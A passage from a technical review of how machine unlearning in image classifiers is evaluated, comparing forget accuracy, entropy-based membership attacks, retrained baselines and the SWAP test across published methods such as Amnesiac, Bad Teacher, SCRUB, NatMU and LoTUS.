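If a lower score is better, random labels rank first, ahead of retraining, and fine-tuning ranks last. If a score closer to that of retraining is better, fine-tuning beats random labels by a wide margin. Removing half of the training images gives the same order.

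Shi and colleagues propose a new measure and explain when each convention applies to it. Distance from the retrained model suits privacy requests, while pushing a score to its limit suits the removal of bias or outdated information. This rule is sensible for membership scores too, and it requires evaluators to choose the convention before seeing the results, because otherwise they could make almost any score look good.

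### Why a score needs a retrained baseline

The clearest evidence against reading these scores in isolation comes from He and colleagues. They removed a random 1% of the training images from each of three data sets, retrained five models per data set from scratch, and applied their entropy attack to the removed images.

| Data set | Removed images that the retrained models labelled correctly | Removed images that the attack called members |
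|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.80% | 80.16% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.32% | 55.24% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 68.00% | 49.06% |

None of these models had trained on the removed images, so every removed image that the attack labels a member is a false alarm. False alarms are most common where the task is easiest. A good CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, is confident about most photographs, including new ones.

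An ideal unlearned model would therefore score about 80% on CIFAR-10 and about 49% on TinyImageNet. If scores were judged by how close they are to 50%, perfect forgetting would look very poor on CIFAR-10 and almost perfect on TinyImageNet. An unlearning method that lowered the CIFAR-10 score to 50% would have changed the model's outputs far more than removing the images does.

The baseline also depends on which images the developer removes. When He and colleagues removed an entire class from CIFAR-100, the attack classified between 11% and 27% of that class's images as members in the retrained models, depending on the class. They also grouped the 100 classes into 20 broader ones and removed one of the original classes from its group. In that setting, the baseline was 22% for rockets and 57% for images of the sea.

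These figures make the 0.99 score reported by Cheng and colleagues hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues also removed small classes from the 20 broader ones. In the comparable retrained models of He and colleagues, the attack classified 78% of the rocket images and 43% of the sea images as non-members. One attack uses confidence and the other entropy, but 99% could easily be well above what retraining would give. The score fits Cheng and colleagues' stated aim of reducing the model's performance on the forget set as far as possible, but it is much weaker support for their statement that the method removes the information.

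A baseline from another paper is not a safe substitute. He et al. and Shi et al. both retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers without a random 10% of the images, but used different network designs. The attack classified 80.59% of the removed images as members in He et al. and 86.92% in Shi et al. This gap of more than six points is larger than the gap between fine-tuning and retraining in the table above.

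One retrained model is not enough either, because each retraining run gives a slightly different model. Over five runs, the CIFAR-10 baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.73 points. For one of the small vehicle classes, the baseline was 25.60% with a standard deviation of 3.51 points, so an evaluator who retrained once could easily have obtained 22% or 29%. A method that scores three points away from a single retrained model may be as close to it as another retrained model would be.

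Even a score that matches a reliable baseline doesn't prove that the unlearning worked. He et al. describe how entropy changes when a developer fine-tunes a model on wrong labels for the forget set. At first the model predicts the original label with high confidence, so entropy is low. Entropy rises as the model moves towards the new label, then falls as it becomes confident in that label. The share of examples classed as members falls and then recovers, so it can pass the baseline twice. In one of their long runs, random relabelling came within three points of the retrained model's score while forget accuracy was zero. An evaluator who uses an entropy test should therefore always report forget accuracy as well.

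### Choosing the unseen set

If retraining takes too much compute, unseen examples can provide a rough baseline. In the first recipe, the evaluator applies the trained classifier to a fresh batch of unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. The share it labels as members is the false-positive rate for the unlearned model. If it labels 60% of the forgotten photographs as members but 80% of comparable unseen ones, the model has probably over-forgotten.

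This works only if the unseen examples are comparable to the forget set. They should come from the same source. If the forgotten photographs came from users' phones and the unseen ones from a professional catalogue, the attack may just distinguish phone photographs from catalogue photographs, and so succeed even against a model that has completely unlearned the forget set. The two sets should also have the same mix of classes, because classifiers are less confident about some classes than others, and the same proportions of easy and difficult pictures.

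Duplicates cause errors that are harder to notice. If the unseen set contains a copy of a retained photograph, the model has already trained on it and will be unusually confident about it. This raises the scores of the supposedly unseen examples and can hide a leak. If the retain set contains a copy of a forgotten photograph, the retrained model learns from that copy, so it may stay confident about a photograph that the developer has officially removed. Evaluators should search for resized and cropped versions as well as exact copies.

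The unseen set also must play no part in unlearning. Some methods, such as the one by Kurmanji and colleagues, use held-out examples to decide when to stop. If the evaluator then tests the model on the same examples, the forgotten and unseen errors match partly because the developer chose a stopping point that made them match. Testing on a second unseen set avoids this.

The retrained model is a good check on all of these choices, because the second recipe should do no better than guessing on it. If the classifier is right on 58% of a large held-back sample, the two sets differ for reasons unrelated to unlearning, and the evaluator should fix the unseen set before testing any method. The easiest way to get two matching sets is to draw both at random from one pool before training. This is possible in research but usually not for real deletion requests, because the people who ask for erasure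 are not a random sample.

### A test on which retraining scores perfectly

In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) tried to build the correct baseline into the score. They object to ordinary attack scores on three grounds. Retraining removes the data perfectly but does not always get the best score, because attacks make mistakes. The score also depends on which examples the evaluator feeds to the attack. Different attacks give different scores, with no principled way to combine them. The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2025).

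Their solution borrows from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game that an attacker should not be able to win. The unlearning sample inference game has three stages:

1. The evaluator randomly divides a data set into a retain set, a forget set and an unseen set. The last two are equally large.
2. The developer trains a model on the retain and forget sets together, then applies the unlearning method.
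3. The attacker receives access to the unlearned model and a supply of examples, which come either all from the forget set or all from the unseen set. The attacker has to guess which.

The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "forgotten" in the two cases, averaged over every possible division of the data. For an attacker who sees one example at a time, this is

$$\text{Adv} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left(\text{TPR}_s - \text{FPR}_s\right)\right|$$

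where $s$ runs over the $N$ possible divisions. The method's Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the advantage of the best attacker, so a perfect method scores 1. Taking the best attacker settles the conflict between attacks, because a weaker one can never improve the score.

Averaging over divisions also gives retraining a score of exactly 1. If a photograph looks like training data to every model, the attacker flags it whether it falls in the forget set or the unseen set, and is right only in the first case. The retrained model depends only on the retain set, so swapping the other two sets does not change it, and the correct and incorrect flags cancel in the average.

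Training a model for every division is infeasible, so Tu and colleagues propose an approximation called the SWAP test. The evaluator trains and unlearns a model with one division, repeats this with the forget and unseen sets swapped, then averages the two differences and takes the absolute value. Two unrelated random divisions would not work, because some examples would fall in the forget set both times and others in the unseen set both times. An attacker who had memorised a list of these could win every round, even against retraining.

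They illustrate the test with six examples, A to F, and an attack that flags A, E and F on any retrained model. One unlearning method leaves a slight trace that makes forgotten examples a little more likely to be flagged, and a worse one leaves a trace twice as strong. The table follows from their figures.

| Model | Attack accuracy, A–C forgotten | Attack accuracy, D–F forgotten | SWAP advantage |
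|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 33% | 67% | 0 |
| Slight trace | 50% | 67% | 1/6 |
| Stronger trace | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |

With A, B and C in the forget set, choosing the model whose score is closest to 50% would favor the one with the slight trace over the retrained one. With D, E and F in the forget set, all three models have the same accuracy, so even subtracting the retrained model's score doesn't distinguish them. Only the SWAP test ranks the models correctly in both cases. Using just six examples exaggerates the problem, since large random sets tend to contain similar mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. For small forget sets, though, the example shows the risk of relying on one division.

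Tu and colleagues then tested seven unlearning methods, including retraining, on CIFAR-10. They used four kinds of attack, including one based on shadow models, which an evaluator trains to learn how outputs differ between training and unseen examples. Retraining scored 0.993. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks the parameters that matter most for the forget set, and it scored 0.888. A model with no unlearning still scored 0.587, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to the weakness of current attacks. Because the untouched model scores so high, a score of 0.6 does not mean that a method is 60% of the way to retraining. SSD covered about three quarters of the distance from the untouched model to retraining.

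Ordinary AUC, by contrast, rose from 0.62 for the untouched model to 0.76 after SSD, so by this measure SSD made the forgotten images easier to pick out. Tu and colleagues argue that AUC is unreliable because its ranking of methods was inconsistent when they varied the amount of privacy-protecting noise added during training. They also support their own ranking by noting that SSD was the most recent leading method they tested. A method's reputation comes from earlier evaluations with the disputed measures, so this is weak evidence, and the disagreement over SSD remains unexplained.

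Their theory also links the score to formal guarantees. Some unlearning methods guarantee that no possible result is much more or less likely than it would be after retraining. A parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two likelihoods to $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. For such methods,

$$\text{Adv} \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right)$$

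With $\delta$ near zero, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ limits the advantage to about 0.1. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.1, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. The experiments with deep networks used values of 50 and higher, because smaller ones made the classifiers too inaccurate. Quality fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as the theory suggests, but those experiments could not test the limit. A simpler experiment with linear models used small values. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the measured advantage was 0.003, against a limit of about 0.30, and at $\varepsilon = 0.8$ it was 0.010, against 0.76. The guarantee held, but the limit was far too loose to predict the measured advantage.

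Small experiments seem more reliable for ranking the best methods than for estimating their scores. With a tenth of the data, the top three approximate methods ranked in the same order as with all of it. But a method that deliberately increases the model's error on the forget set scored 0.12 on the small data set and 0.66 on the full one. The classifiers were also weak. After setting data aside for the attacks and the other sets, Tu and colleagues had about 30% of CIFAR-10 left for training, and accuracy was only 66%. The same design reached 91% with the full data set and standard image variations. Classifiers trained on so little data probably overfit more, so they may have been easier to attack than a well-trained model.

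The SWAP test suits researchers who compare methods before deployment, because they control the training and can exchange the two sets. A regulator who examines a finished model cannot ask for a version trained on the unseen set instead. The proof that retraining scores perfectly also assumes that the forget set is a random sample. Tu and colleagues note that the proof does not hold when the data is split in other ways, and their standard example of a non-random request is removing an entire class.

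## Random examples: accuracy matches retraining and confidence does not

A model retrained without a random sample of photographs still labels most of them correctly. A suitably tuned unlearning method can match this forget accuracy, but the probabilities it produces for the forgotten photographs often stay far from the retrained model's. These probabilities can also make the photographs easier to identify than they were before unlearning.

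### An early warning from entropy

Golatkar and colleagues compared accuracy and entropy in an early study of unlearning for deep networks. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of ten celebrities, then tried to remove 100 images of one class. One method, random relabelling, gives the forgotten images random labels and continues training. Another, gradient ascent, continues training to increase the loss on the forgotten images. Their own two methods add noise to the parameters, mostly where it does little harm to performance on the retained images.

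| Model | Forgotten CIFAR-10 images labelled wrongly | Forgotten faces labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrained | 19.3% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the retained images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random relabelling | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Noise based on parameter importance | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Noise found by optimisation | 6.3% | 8.0% |

Importance-based noise came closest to the retrained model's error on CIFAR-10, but it left the model with an error of 8.0% on retained images, compared with zero after retraining, and 19.8% on test images, compared with 14.6%.

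Golatkar and colleagues also plotted the entropy of each model's outputs. In the original model, the forgotten images had the same low entropy as the rest of the training data. The retrained model was less confident about them, and the two noise methods moved the original model in that direction. After random relabelling, their entropies bunched tightly around the chance level, which for ten labels is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. A model that had never trained on these images would not guess at random on all of them, so the bunching makes them stand out. This result led Golatkar and colleagues to warn of a Streisand effect.

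Golatkar and colleagues also measured how quickly the models relearned the forgotten data. They resumed training on the full data set and counted the passes through the data until the loss fell below a fixed threshold. The models produced by fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random relabelling relearned quickly, while those with added noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. They concluded that the models that relearned quickly had kept most of the information in their parameters and that only their outputs had changed.

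These experiments do not yet show that an unlearned model can match a retrained one in accuracy but differ in entropy. After random relabelling, the model misclassified none of the 100 CIFAR-10 images, while the retrained model misclassified 19.3%. Random relabelling came close to the retrained model's accuracy only when a whole class was removed. A clean comparison of entropy would need models with matching accuracy.

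### The same accuracy with very different entropies

He and colleagues did this when they removed a random 1% of CIFAR-100, or 500 images. They compared five ways of altering the original model:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retained images alone.
- Amnesiac is a form of random relabelling. It trains on the retained images and on the forgotten ones with wrong labels.
- SalUn does the same but freezes the parameters that matter least for the forgotten images.
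- Bad Teacher trains the model to copy an untrained network on the forgotten images and the original model on the retained ones. The untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the labels.
- NatMU, their own method, blends each forgotten image with retained images of other classes and uses the labels of the retained images.

They then applied the entropy attack described in the previous section. The last column below is a rough estimate, based on the other figures, of how accurately the attack would tell forgotten images from unseen ones, given equal numbers of each. It assumes that every model has the same false-alarm rate on unseen images as the retrained one.

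| Model | Forget accuracy | Forgotten images called members | Estimated accuracy in telling forgotten from unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 75.32% | 55.24% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.28% | 66.24% | 56% |
| Amnesiac | 75.68% | 7.32% | 74% |
| Bad Teacher | 74.20% | 2.36% | 76% |
| SalUn | 74.60% | 22.02% | 67% |
| NatMU | 75.08% | 41.72% | 57% |

Amnesiac's forget accuracy is within half a point of the retrained model's, but the attack classifies only about 37 of the 500 images as members, compared with 276 for the retrained model. Bad Teacher would score best if the goal were to have as few images as possible classified as members. However, its forgotten images would also be the easiest for an attacker to identify, by looking for unusually high entropy. Fine-tuning barely forgets anything, but by this estimate it exposes the images much less than Bad Teacher does.

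The accuracies match closely because He and colleagues first tuned each method to bring forget accuracy near the retrained model's. Their finding is how far the entropies remain from the retrained model's once accuracy is right. They also report that as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, increases from zero, forget accuracy and the share of members both fall, but the share of members falls faster. When the share of members reaches the retrained model's level, forget accuracy is still much too high. No learning rate fixes both, and they gave priority to accuracy because they consider it more important for unlearning.

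This tuning needs a retrained model, which a developer who uses approximate unlearning normally doesn't have. He et al. tested a realistic substitute, which was to remove 1% of the images using the settings that had worked for removing 10%. Forget accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 29% for Amnesiac, 38% for SalUn and 40% for Bad Teacher. NatMU did much better, at 74%. A developer without a retrained model could therefore easily fail to match retraining on both accuracy and confidence.

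The other data sets showed the same pattern to different degrees. On TinyImageNet, the attack classified 49.06% of the removed images as members for the retrained model, but only 10.69% after SalUn, 0.90% after Amnesiac and none after Bad Teacher. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, with 80.16% for the retrained model and between 45% and 57% for the three methods.

Averaging the gaps doesn't solve the problem, because a mean of absolute gaps combines opposite failures. He et al. summarise each method by its mean distance from the retrained model in test accuracy, forget accuracy and share of members. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning has a mean gap of 7.36 points, which is better than SalUn at 11.32, Amnesiac at 16.10 and Bad Teacher at 18.01. But fine-tuning misses by about 11 points on each of the two forgetting measures because it forgets too little, while the other three match the retrained model's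 accuracy but push entropy too far.

### Where each method pushes the probabilities

The mismatch follows from the targets that the methods set. Suppose training could change the raw scores for one image directly, without affecting any other image. If the target probability for label $k$ is $t_k$ and the current probability is $p_k$, a small training step changes the raw score by

$$\Delta z_k \propto t_k - p_k$$

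The step shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. Under relabelling, the target is probability 1 for a wrong label, so training ends with a confident mistake and zero entropy. Bad Teacher's target is close to an even spread across the labels, so training ends near the maximum entropy, which is 4.61 nats for 100 labels. A retrained model would normally give neither output, because it is confident about easy photographs and less confident about hard ones. These methods can therefore match it only before their outputs reach the target.

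Under relabelling, entropy rises and then falls, as the previous section explained. A simplified example with two labels shows why it is a bad idea to stop when accuracy matches that of a retrained model. In this example, a photograph shows a cat and the developer has relabelled it "dog".

| Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Labelled correctly? | Top-class confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
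| 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | No | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | No | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Entropy is near its peak at 0.70, while the label is still correct. If the developer stops when three quarters of the forgotten photographs are still correct, many of them will be close to the point where the label becomes wrong. Forget accuracy looks right because most photographs haven't reached that point, and the attack finds few members because most are moving towards it. True-label probability is safer here than entropy or top-class confidence, because it falls all the way down the table and does not return to its starting value.

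Entropy peaks at 0.69 nats in this example, far below the 2.30 that Golatkar and colleagues observed. Their peak was probably higher because many similar images received different random labels. Until the network memorises each image's label, its best prediction for any of these images is an even spread over the labels. If the developer draws new random labels during training, the network has no fixed labels to memorise, and entropy may never come back down.

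Bad Teacher preserves accuracy for a different reason. According to He and colleagues, most of its outputs for forgotten images end up between the original confident prediction and an even spread. Halfway between the two, with 100 labels, the correct label has a probability of 0.505 and each of the others has 0.005. The prediction is still correct, but the entropy is 2.97 nats. Any such mixture ranks the correct label first until the spread is completely even. The retained images keep their confident outputs, so the attack can easily separate the two groups.

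Gradient ascent has no target at all. It reverses the ordinary training step for the correct label $y$:

$$\Delta z_y \propto -(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_k \propto p_k \quad \text{for } k \ne y$$

The first steps are small, because $1-p_y$ is tiny when the model gives the label a high probability, and they grow as that probability falls. The wrong label with the highest probability gains the most, so the output tends to concentrate on that label. Entropy rises and falls much as it does under relabelling, but the process has no natural end, because the loss can increase without limit. Golatkar and colleagues capped the loss at the chance level, which for ten labels corresponds to a true-label probability of 0.1.

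On random subsets, gradient ascent often fails before reaching that stage. He et al. could not make either gradient ascent or selective synaptic dampening forget effectively while keeping a decent classifier. Both methods depend on the forgotten and retained images pulling the parameters in different directions, but randomly chosen images pull them in nearly the same direction as the rest. Gradient ascent did better when the forget set was a distinct group. When sea images were removed from a broader class, its forget accuracy was 78.20%, against 80.08% for retraining, but the attack classified 41.40% of the images as members, against 57.36% for retraining.

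### What happens when unlearning runs longer

A developer without a retrained model may reasonably train for longer to make sure the model forgets. He and colleagues tried this by increasing only the number of passes through the data, from 5 to 20. The figures below are for removing a random 10% of TinyImageNet.

| Model | Forget accuracy, 5 passes | Called members, 5 passes | Forget accuracy, 20 passes | Called members, 20 passes |
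|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 66.65% | 1.25% | 0.00% | 44.08% |
| SalUn | 66.79% | 10.96% | 0.15% | 52.17% |
| Bad Teacher | 66.17% | 0.00% | 47.65% | 0.00% |

The retrained model's forget accuracy was 66.00%, and the attack called 46.75% of the forget images members. After 5 passes, Amnesiac's accuracy nearly matched the retrained model's, but its entropies did not. After 20 passes, the long run mentioned in the previous section, the attack called almost the right share of images members, but Amnesiac labeled none of them correctly. The longer run also damaged the classifier in general, lowering its accuracy on test images from 61.62% to 57.62%, compared with 65.47% after retraining.

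Bad Teacher behaves as its target predicts. Accuracy falls more slowly, and the attack finds no members however long the training lasts.

NatMU avoids much of this because its labels are partly true. When a forgotten cat is blended with a retained butterfly and labelled "butterfly", the model can reduce its loss by recognizing the butterfly, without learning that a cat is something else. NatMU makes four such blends for each forgotten image, using the classes that the original model ranked highest after the correct one. On CIFAR-100 with 1% removed, NatMU's forget accuracy was still 71.56% after 20 passes, while Amnesiac's had fallen to zero.

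NatMU removes most of the contradiction from the labels, which reduced the mismatch with the retrained model's entropies but did not eliminate it. In the shorter run on the same data, the attack classified 41.72% of the forgotten images as members, 13.5 points below the retrained figure. The standard deviation between runs was under one point, too small to explain the gap.

### Going back to a reference error

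Another response is to let the method overshoot and then undo part of the work. Kurmanji and colleagues do this with SCRUB, which starts from a copy of the original model and trains it to agree with the original on retained images and disagree with it on forgotten ones. If $d(x)$ measures how far the copy's probabilities for image $x$ have moved from the original's, and $\ell(x)$ is the ordinary loss, SCRUB minimises

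$$\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{x \in \text{retain}}\big[\alpha\, d(x) + \gamma\, \ell(x)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in \text{forget}} d(x)$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the two sets, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the weight on preserving the retained data. The measure $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the original model is almost certain of the correct label, $d$ is almost equal to $-\ln p_y$, so the last term acts much like gradient ascent and has no natural stopping point either. SCRUB alternates between passes that increase disagreement on the forget set and passes that repair the retain set, then finishes with extra repair passes.

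The rewinding step described in the opening section uses the final copy's error on held-out images as its reference. Kurmanji and colleagues reason that this copy has forgotten as much as it ever will, so its remaining correct answers on those images must come from the retained data.

They tested this by removing 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class and training an attack to distinguish forgotten images from unseen ones by their losses.

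| Model (ResNet-18 network) | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.33% |
| SCRUB without rewinding | 78.00% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.67% |
| Retrained | 54.00% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the forgotten images easier to identify than they were before unlearning. This is a Streisand effect in the strict sense, because the comparison is with the original model and not just with a retrained one. Rewinding removed most of the problem, although it selects a copy by error and ignores the probabilities. The remaining gap of 4.67 points is hard to interpret, because 100 forgotten images allow at most 200 guesses in each of the three runs.

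The results depend heavily on the model. On a second network, All-CNN, SCRUB reduced attack accuracy from 71.40% to 54.30% without any rewinding, while Bad Teacher increased it to 77.67%. On ResNet-18, Bad Teacher had reduced it from 65.33% to 59.67%.

Rewinding can only choose from the copies that SCRUB produced, so it works well if one of them has both a suitable error and suitable probabilities. The learning-rate results of He and colleagues suggest that relabelling may never produce such a copy. Kurmanji and colleagues also note that SCRUB sometimes ends with too low an error on the forget set, because they tune it to protect the retained data. In that case, rewinding cannot help because no earlier copy has forgotten enough.

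### Flattening the outputs by a controlled amount

Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025), in *LoTUS*, try to control the rise in entropy directly. Their method trains a copy of the original model to imitate the original's outputs. For forgotten images, it first flattens those outputs with a temperature that changes during unlearning:

$$T = \exp\big(\alpha\,(A_f - A_u)\big)$$

Here $A_f$ is the copy's current accuracy on the forget set, $A_u$ is the original model's accuracy on unseen images, and $\alpha$ is a constant that they set to 2. If the copy labels all the forgotten images correctly and the original labels 60% of unseen ones correctly, the temperature is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. As the two accuracies converge, the temperature falls to 1 and the flattening stops. If $A_f$ drops below $A_u$, the temperature falls below 1 and sharpens the outputs. Temperature never changes which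 label ranks first, so the method also adds random noise to the raw scores.

LoTUS therefore changes entropy but uses accuracy to decide how much. Spartalis and colleagues justify this by arguing that an unlearned model's output should reveal no more about a forgotten image than the original model's output reveals about an unseen one. How much an output reveals is difficult to compute, so they use accuracy instead, citing Fano's inequality. The inequality sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of uncertainty, but a high error rate doesn't imply high uncertainty, because a model can be certain of its wrong answers. Equal accuracies therefore don't guarantee equal uncertainty, as the relabelling results show.

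The researchers removed 10% of the training images, or about 16% for MUFAC, a collection of face photographs. They judged attack scores by how far they were from the retrained model's scores. The Vision Transformer is a newer type of image network than ResNet-18.

| Network and data | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, LoTUS | Attack score, retrained | Attack score, LoTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
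| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92% | 96% | 72% | 71% |
| Vision Transformer, TinyImageNet | 90% | 96% | 76% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 57% | 81% | 49% | 28% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 58% | 91% | 30% | 53% |
| ResNet-18, MUFAC | 47% | 86% | 48% | 53% |

On the Vision Transformer, the usual disagreement is reversed, with the attack score matching retraining almost exactly and forget accuracy too high. On ResNet-18, forget accuracy is between 24 and 39 points too high, and the attack score can be too high or too low. The temperature rule may contribute to this, because the flattening weakens as forget accuracy approaches its target, and the copy goes back to imitating the original model's confident outputs.

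Spartalis and colleagues interpret the high forget accuracy as preserved usefulness, not poor unlearning. This is hard to accept for MUFAC, where the LoTUS model labels 86% of the forgotten faces correctly, compared with 47% for a model that never trained on them. Most of that difference presumably comes from the LoTUS model's earlier training on those faces.

Their stronger argument rests on a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the unlearned and retrained models' full probabilities for each image. For an unlearned output $p$ and a retrained output $q$ with average $m$, it is

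$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The divergence is zero only when the two outputs are identical. Suppose a retrained model outputs D from the earlier example, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), for a cat photograph. The divergence from D is 0.13 for the confident correct output A, 0.34 for the confident wrong output B, and 0.04 for the nearly even output C. Unlike entropy or accuracy, the divergence has a different value for each of the four outputs.

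LoTUS had the lowest divergence, or tied for it, in every setting in the table, but its divergence was sometimes still high. On MUFAC, it was well over 100 times greater with ResNet-18 than with the Vision Transformer. Measuring divergence also requires a retrained model, so Spartalis and colleagues offer a substitute that compares the unlearned model's average output for each class of forgotten images with the original model's average for unseen images of that class. Across methods, the substitute correlated strongly with the full measure, at 0.92 on average. But because it compares averages, errors in opposite directions on two cat photographs can cancel out.

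### How well the mismatch holds up

Spartalis and colleagues also ran random relabelling, Bad Teacher and SalUn, so their paper is a partial check on He and colleagues' findings. It is not a replication, because they took each method's settings from its original paper and did not match the accuracies first.

The mismatch nearly disappeared on the Vision Transformer. With 10% of CIFAR-100 removed, random relabelling had a forget accuracy of 94%, compared with 92% for retraining, and an attack score of 74%, compared with 72%. There was probably little to forget, because training on an image made only a small difference to accuracy. The retrained transformer labelled 96% of its training images correctly and 92% of the removed ones.

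ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet looks more like the earlier result. After random relabelling, forget accuracy was 56%, close to the retrained model's 58%, but the attack score was zero, compared with 30% for the retrained model. But accuracy on the retained images had also dropped from 100% to 73%. Fine-tuning had an attack score of zero too, although it never trains on wrong labels for the forgotten images. General damage to the model could therefore explain the zero just as well as relabelling could.

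On CIFAR-10, the same network gave results too unstable to use. The attack score after random relabelling averaged 48% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 50 points.

He and colleagues' five-run experiments are still the better evidence, because accuracy on test images stayed close to the retrained model's when they removed 1% of the data. The transformer results suggest that these findings have limits. The mismatch in confidence is probably largest in networks that memorise a lot, and small when the original model responded to training and unseen images in almost the same way.

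### Training against an attacker

A developer can also make the membership attack part of the unlearning procedure, an approach known as adversarial unlearning. One version alternates between two steps. An attacker learns to separate the model's outputs for forgotten images from its outputs for unseen ones, and the model then changes so that this attacker does worse, while the ordinary loss keeps its accuracy on the retained images high. In symbols, the procedure looks for

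$$\min_{\text{model}}\;\max_{\text{attacker}}\;\big[\,\text{retain loss} + \lambda \times \text{attacker's success}\,\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of defeating the attacker. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a sensible place to stop. Once forgotten and unseen images look alike, the attacker can only guess, and pushing the forgotten images further would help it again. That holds only if the attacker compares forgotten images with unseen ones. Minimising the share of members found by an attack trained on retained and test images would reward the same excess as Bad Teacher.

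The attacker's inputs matter just as much. If the attacker receives only entropy, the model can pass its test while giving the forgotten images wrong labels. An attacker that receives all the probabilities and the correct label would detect this. He et al. point out more generally that careful tuning can bring one measure close to its value under retraining without doing the same for the others. An attacker used during training is another measure to which the model can be tuned, so the developer has to test the finished model with a different attacker and a second unseen set.

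Even an attacker with all the probabilities may miss differences in confidence if it applies the same rule to every photograph, because too much confidence on hard photographs can offset too little on easy ones.

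## Whole classes: zero accuracy and what the probabilities still show

Some deletion requests cover every example of a label. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Boundary Unlearning* that erasing one person's data in face recognition means removing a whole class. Forget accuracy is an incomplete measure even when a developer removes random examples, and it is almost useless when they remove a class, because retraining and nearly every other method bring it to zero.

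### How little it takes to reach zero

When a model is retrained without any photographs of cars, nothing in its training favours the answer "car". If its last layer still has an output for that label, training keeps lowering that output, because "car" is the wrong answer for every retained photograph.

A developer can get the same zero without unlearning anything, by leaving the parameters alone and deleting the "car" score before softmax. The other labels then share out the missing probability in proportion to what they already had:

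$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_{\text{car}}} \quad \text{for } k \ne \text{car}$$

Here is a hypothetical photograph of a car, with four labels:

| Model | "Car" | "Truck" | "Ship" | "Cat" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Original with filter | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

True-label probability is zero in both of the last two rows, so it is no more useful here than accuracy, although it was a safer signal than entropy for random examples. The useful information for whole classes is in the probabilities of the other labels, which entropy and top-class confidence at least partly reflect.

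### Removing the sea from CIFAR-100

He and colleagues removed all the photographs of the sea from CIFAR-100 and applied their entropy attack to them.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Removed images called members |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00% | 26.84% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.00% | 9.64% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.40% | 48.60% |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 5.00% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 4.60% |
| Bad Teacher | 15.76% | 0.00% |
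| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 0.00% | 0.44% |
| NatMU | 0.00% | 30.56% |

SSD and gradient ascent have nearly the same accuracy, but their entropy differs from the retrained model's in opposite directions. Gradient ascent leaves the model too confident about the sea photographs, and SSD leaves it uncertain about almost all of them. SSD's share was also too low for the other two classes that He and colleagues removed, but gradient ascent's was not consistently too high. For rockets it was 6.60%, against 14.64% after retraining.

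Fine-tuning reaches zero accuracy on a forgotten class, although it barely forgets random examples. Once every sea photograph is removed, no training example is labelled "sea". Sometimes He and colleagues also reset the network's last layer before fine-tuning. A new last layer trained only on the other 99 classes will not learn to answer "sea", however much the earlier layers still encode about it.

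Zero accuracy also removes a warning that developers get when the forgotten examples are random. When He and colleagues extended training from 5 passes to 20, the share of sea photographs classified as members rose from 5% to 81% for Amnesiac and from 5% to 90% for SalUn, as the models became confident in the wrong labels. With random examples, a collapse in forget accuracy would reveal this problem. Here accuracy was zero before and after, so a developer without a retrained model for comparison could pass the correct value of 27% without noticing.

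### Removing part of a class

Zero accuracy is the wrong target when the removed images are only part of what a label covers. In He and colleagues' version of the data with 20 broad classes, the retrained model still put 80.08% of the removed sea photographs in the correct broad class. The figure was 45.72% for one kind of vehicle and only 3.04% for rockets. This difference makes sense because the sea shares its broad class with clouds, mountains and plains, while rockets share theirs with tractors, tanks and lawn mowers, which look nothing like rockets.

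A forget accuracy near zero is therefore about right for rockets, but for the sea it is a sign of severe over-forgetting. SSD's 49.68% on the sea photographs is already 30 points too low, even though it is well above zero.

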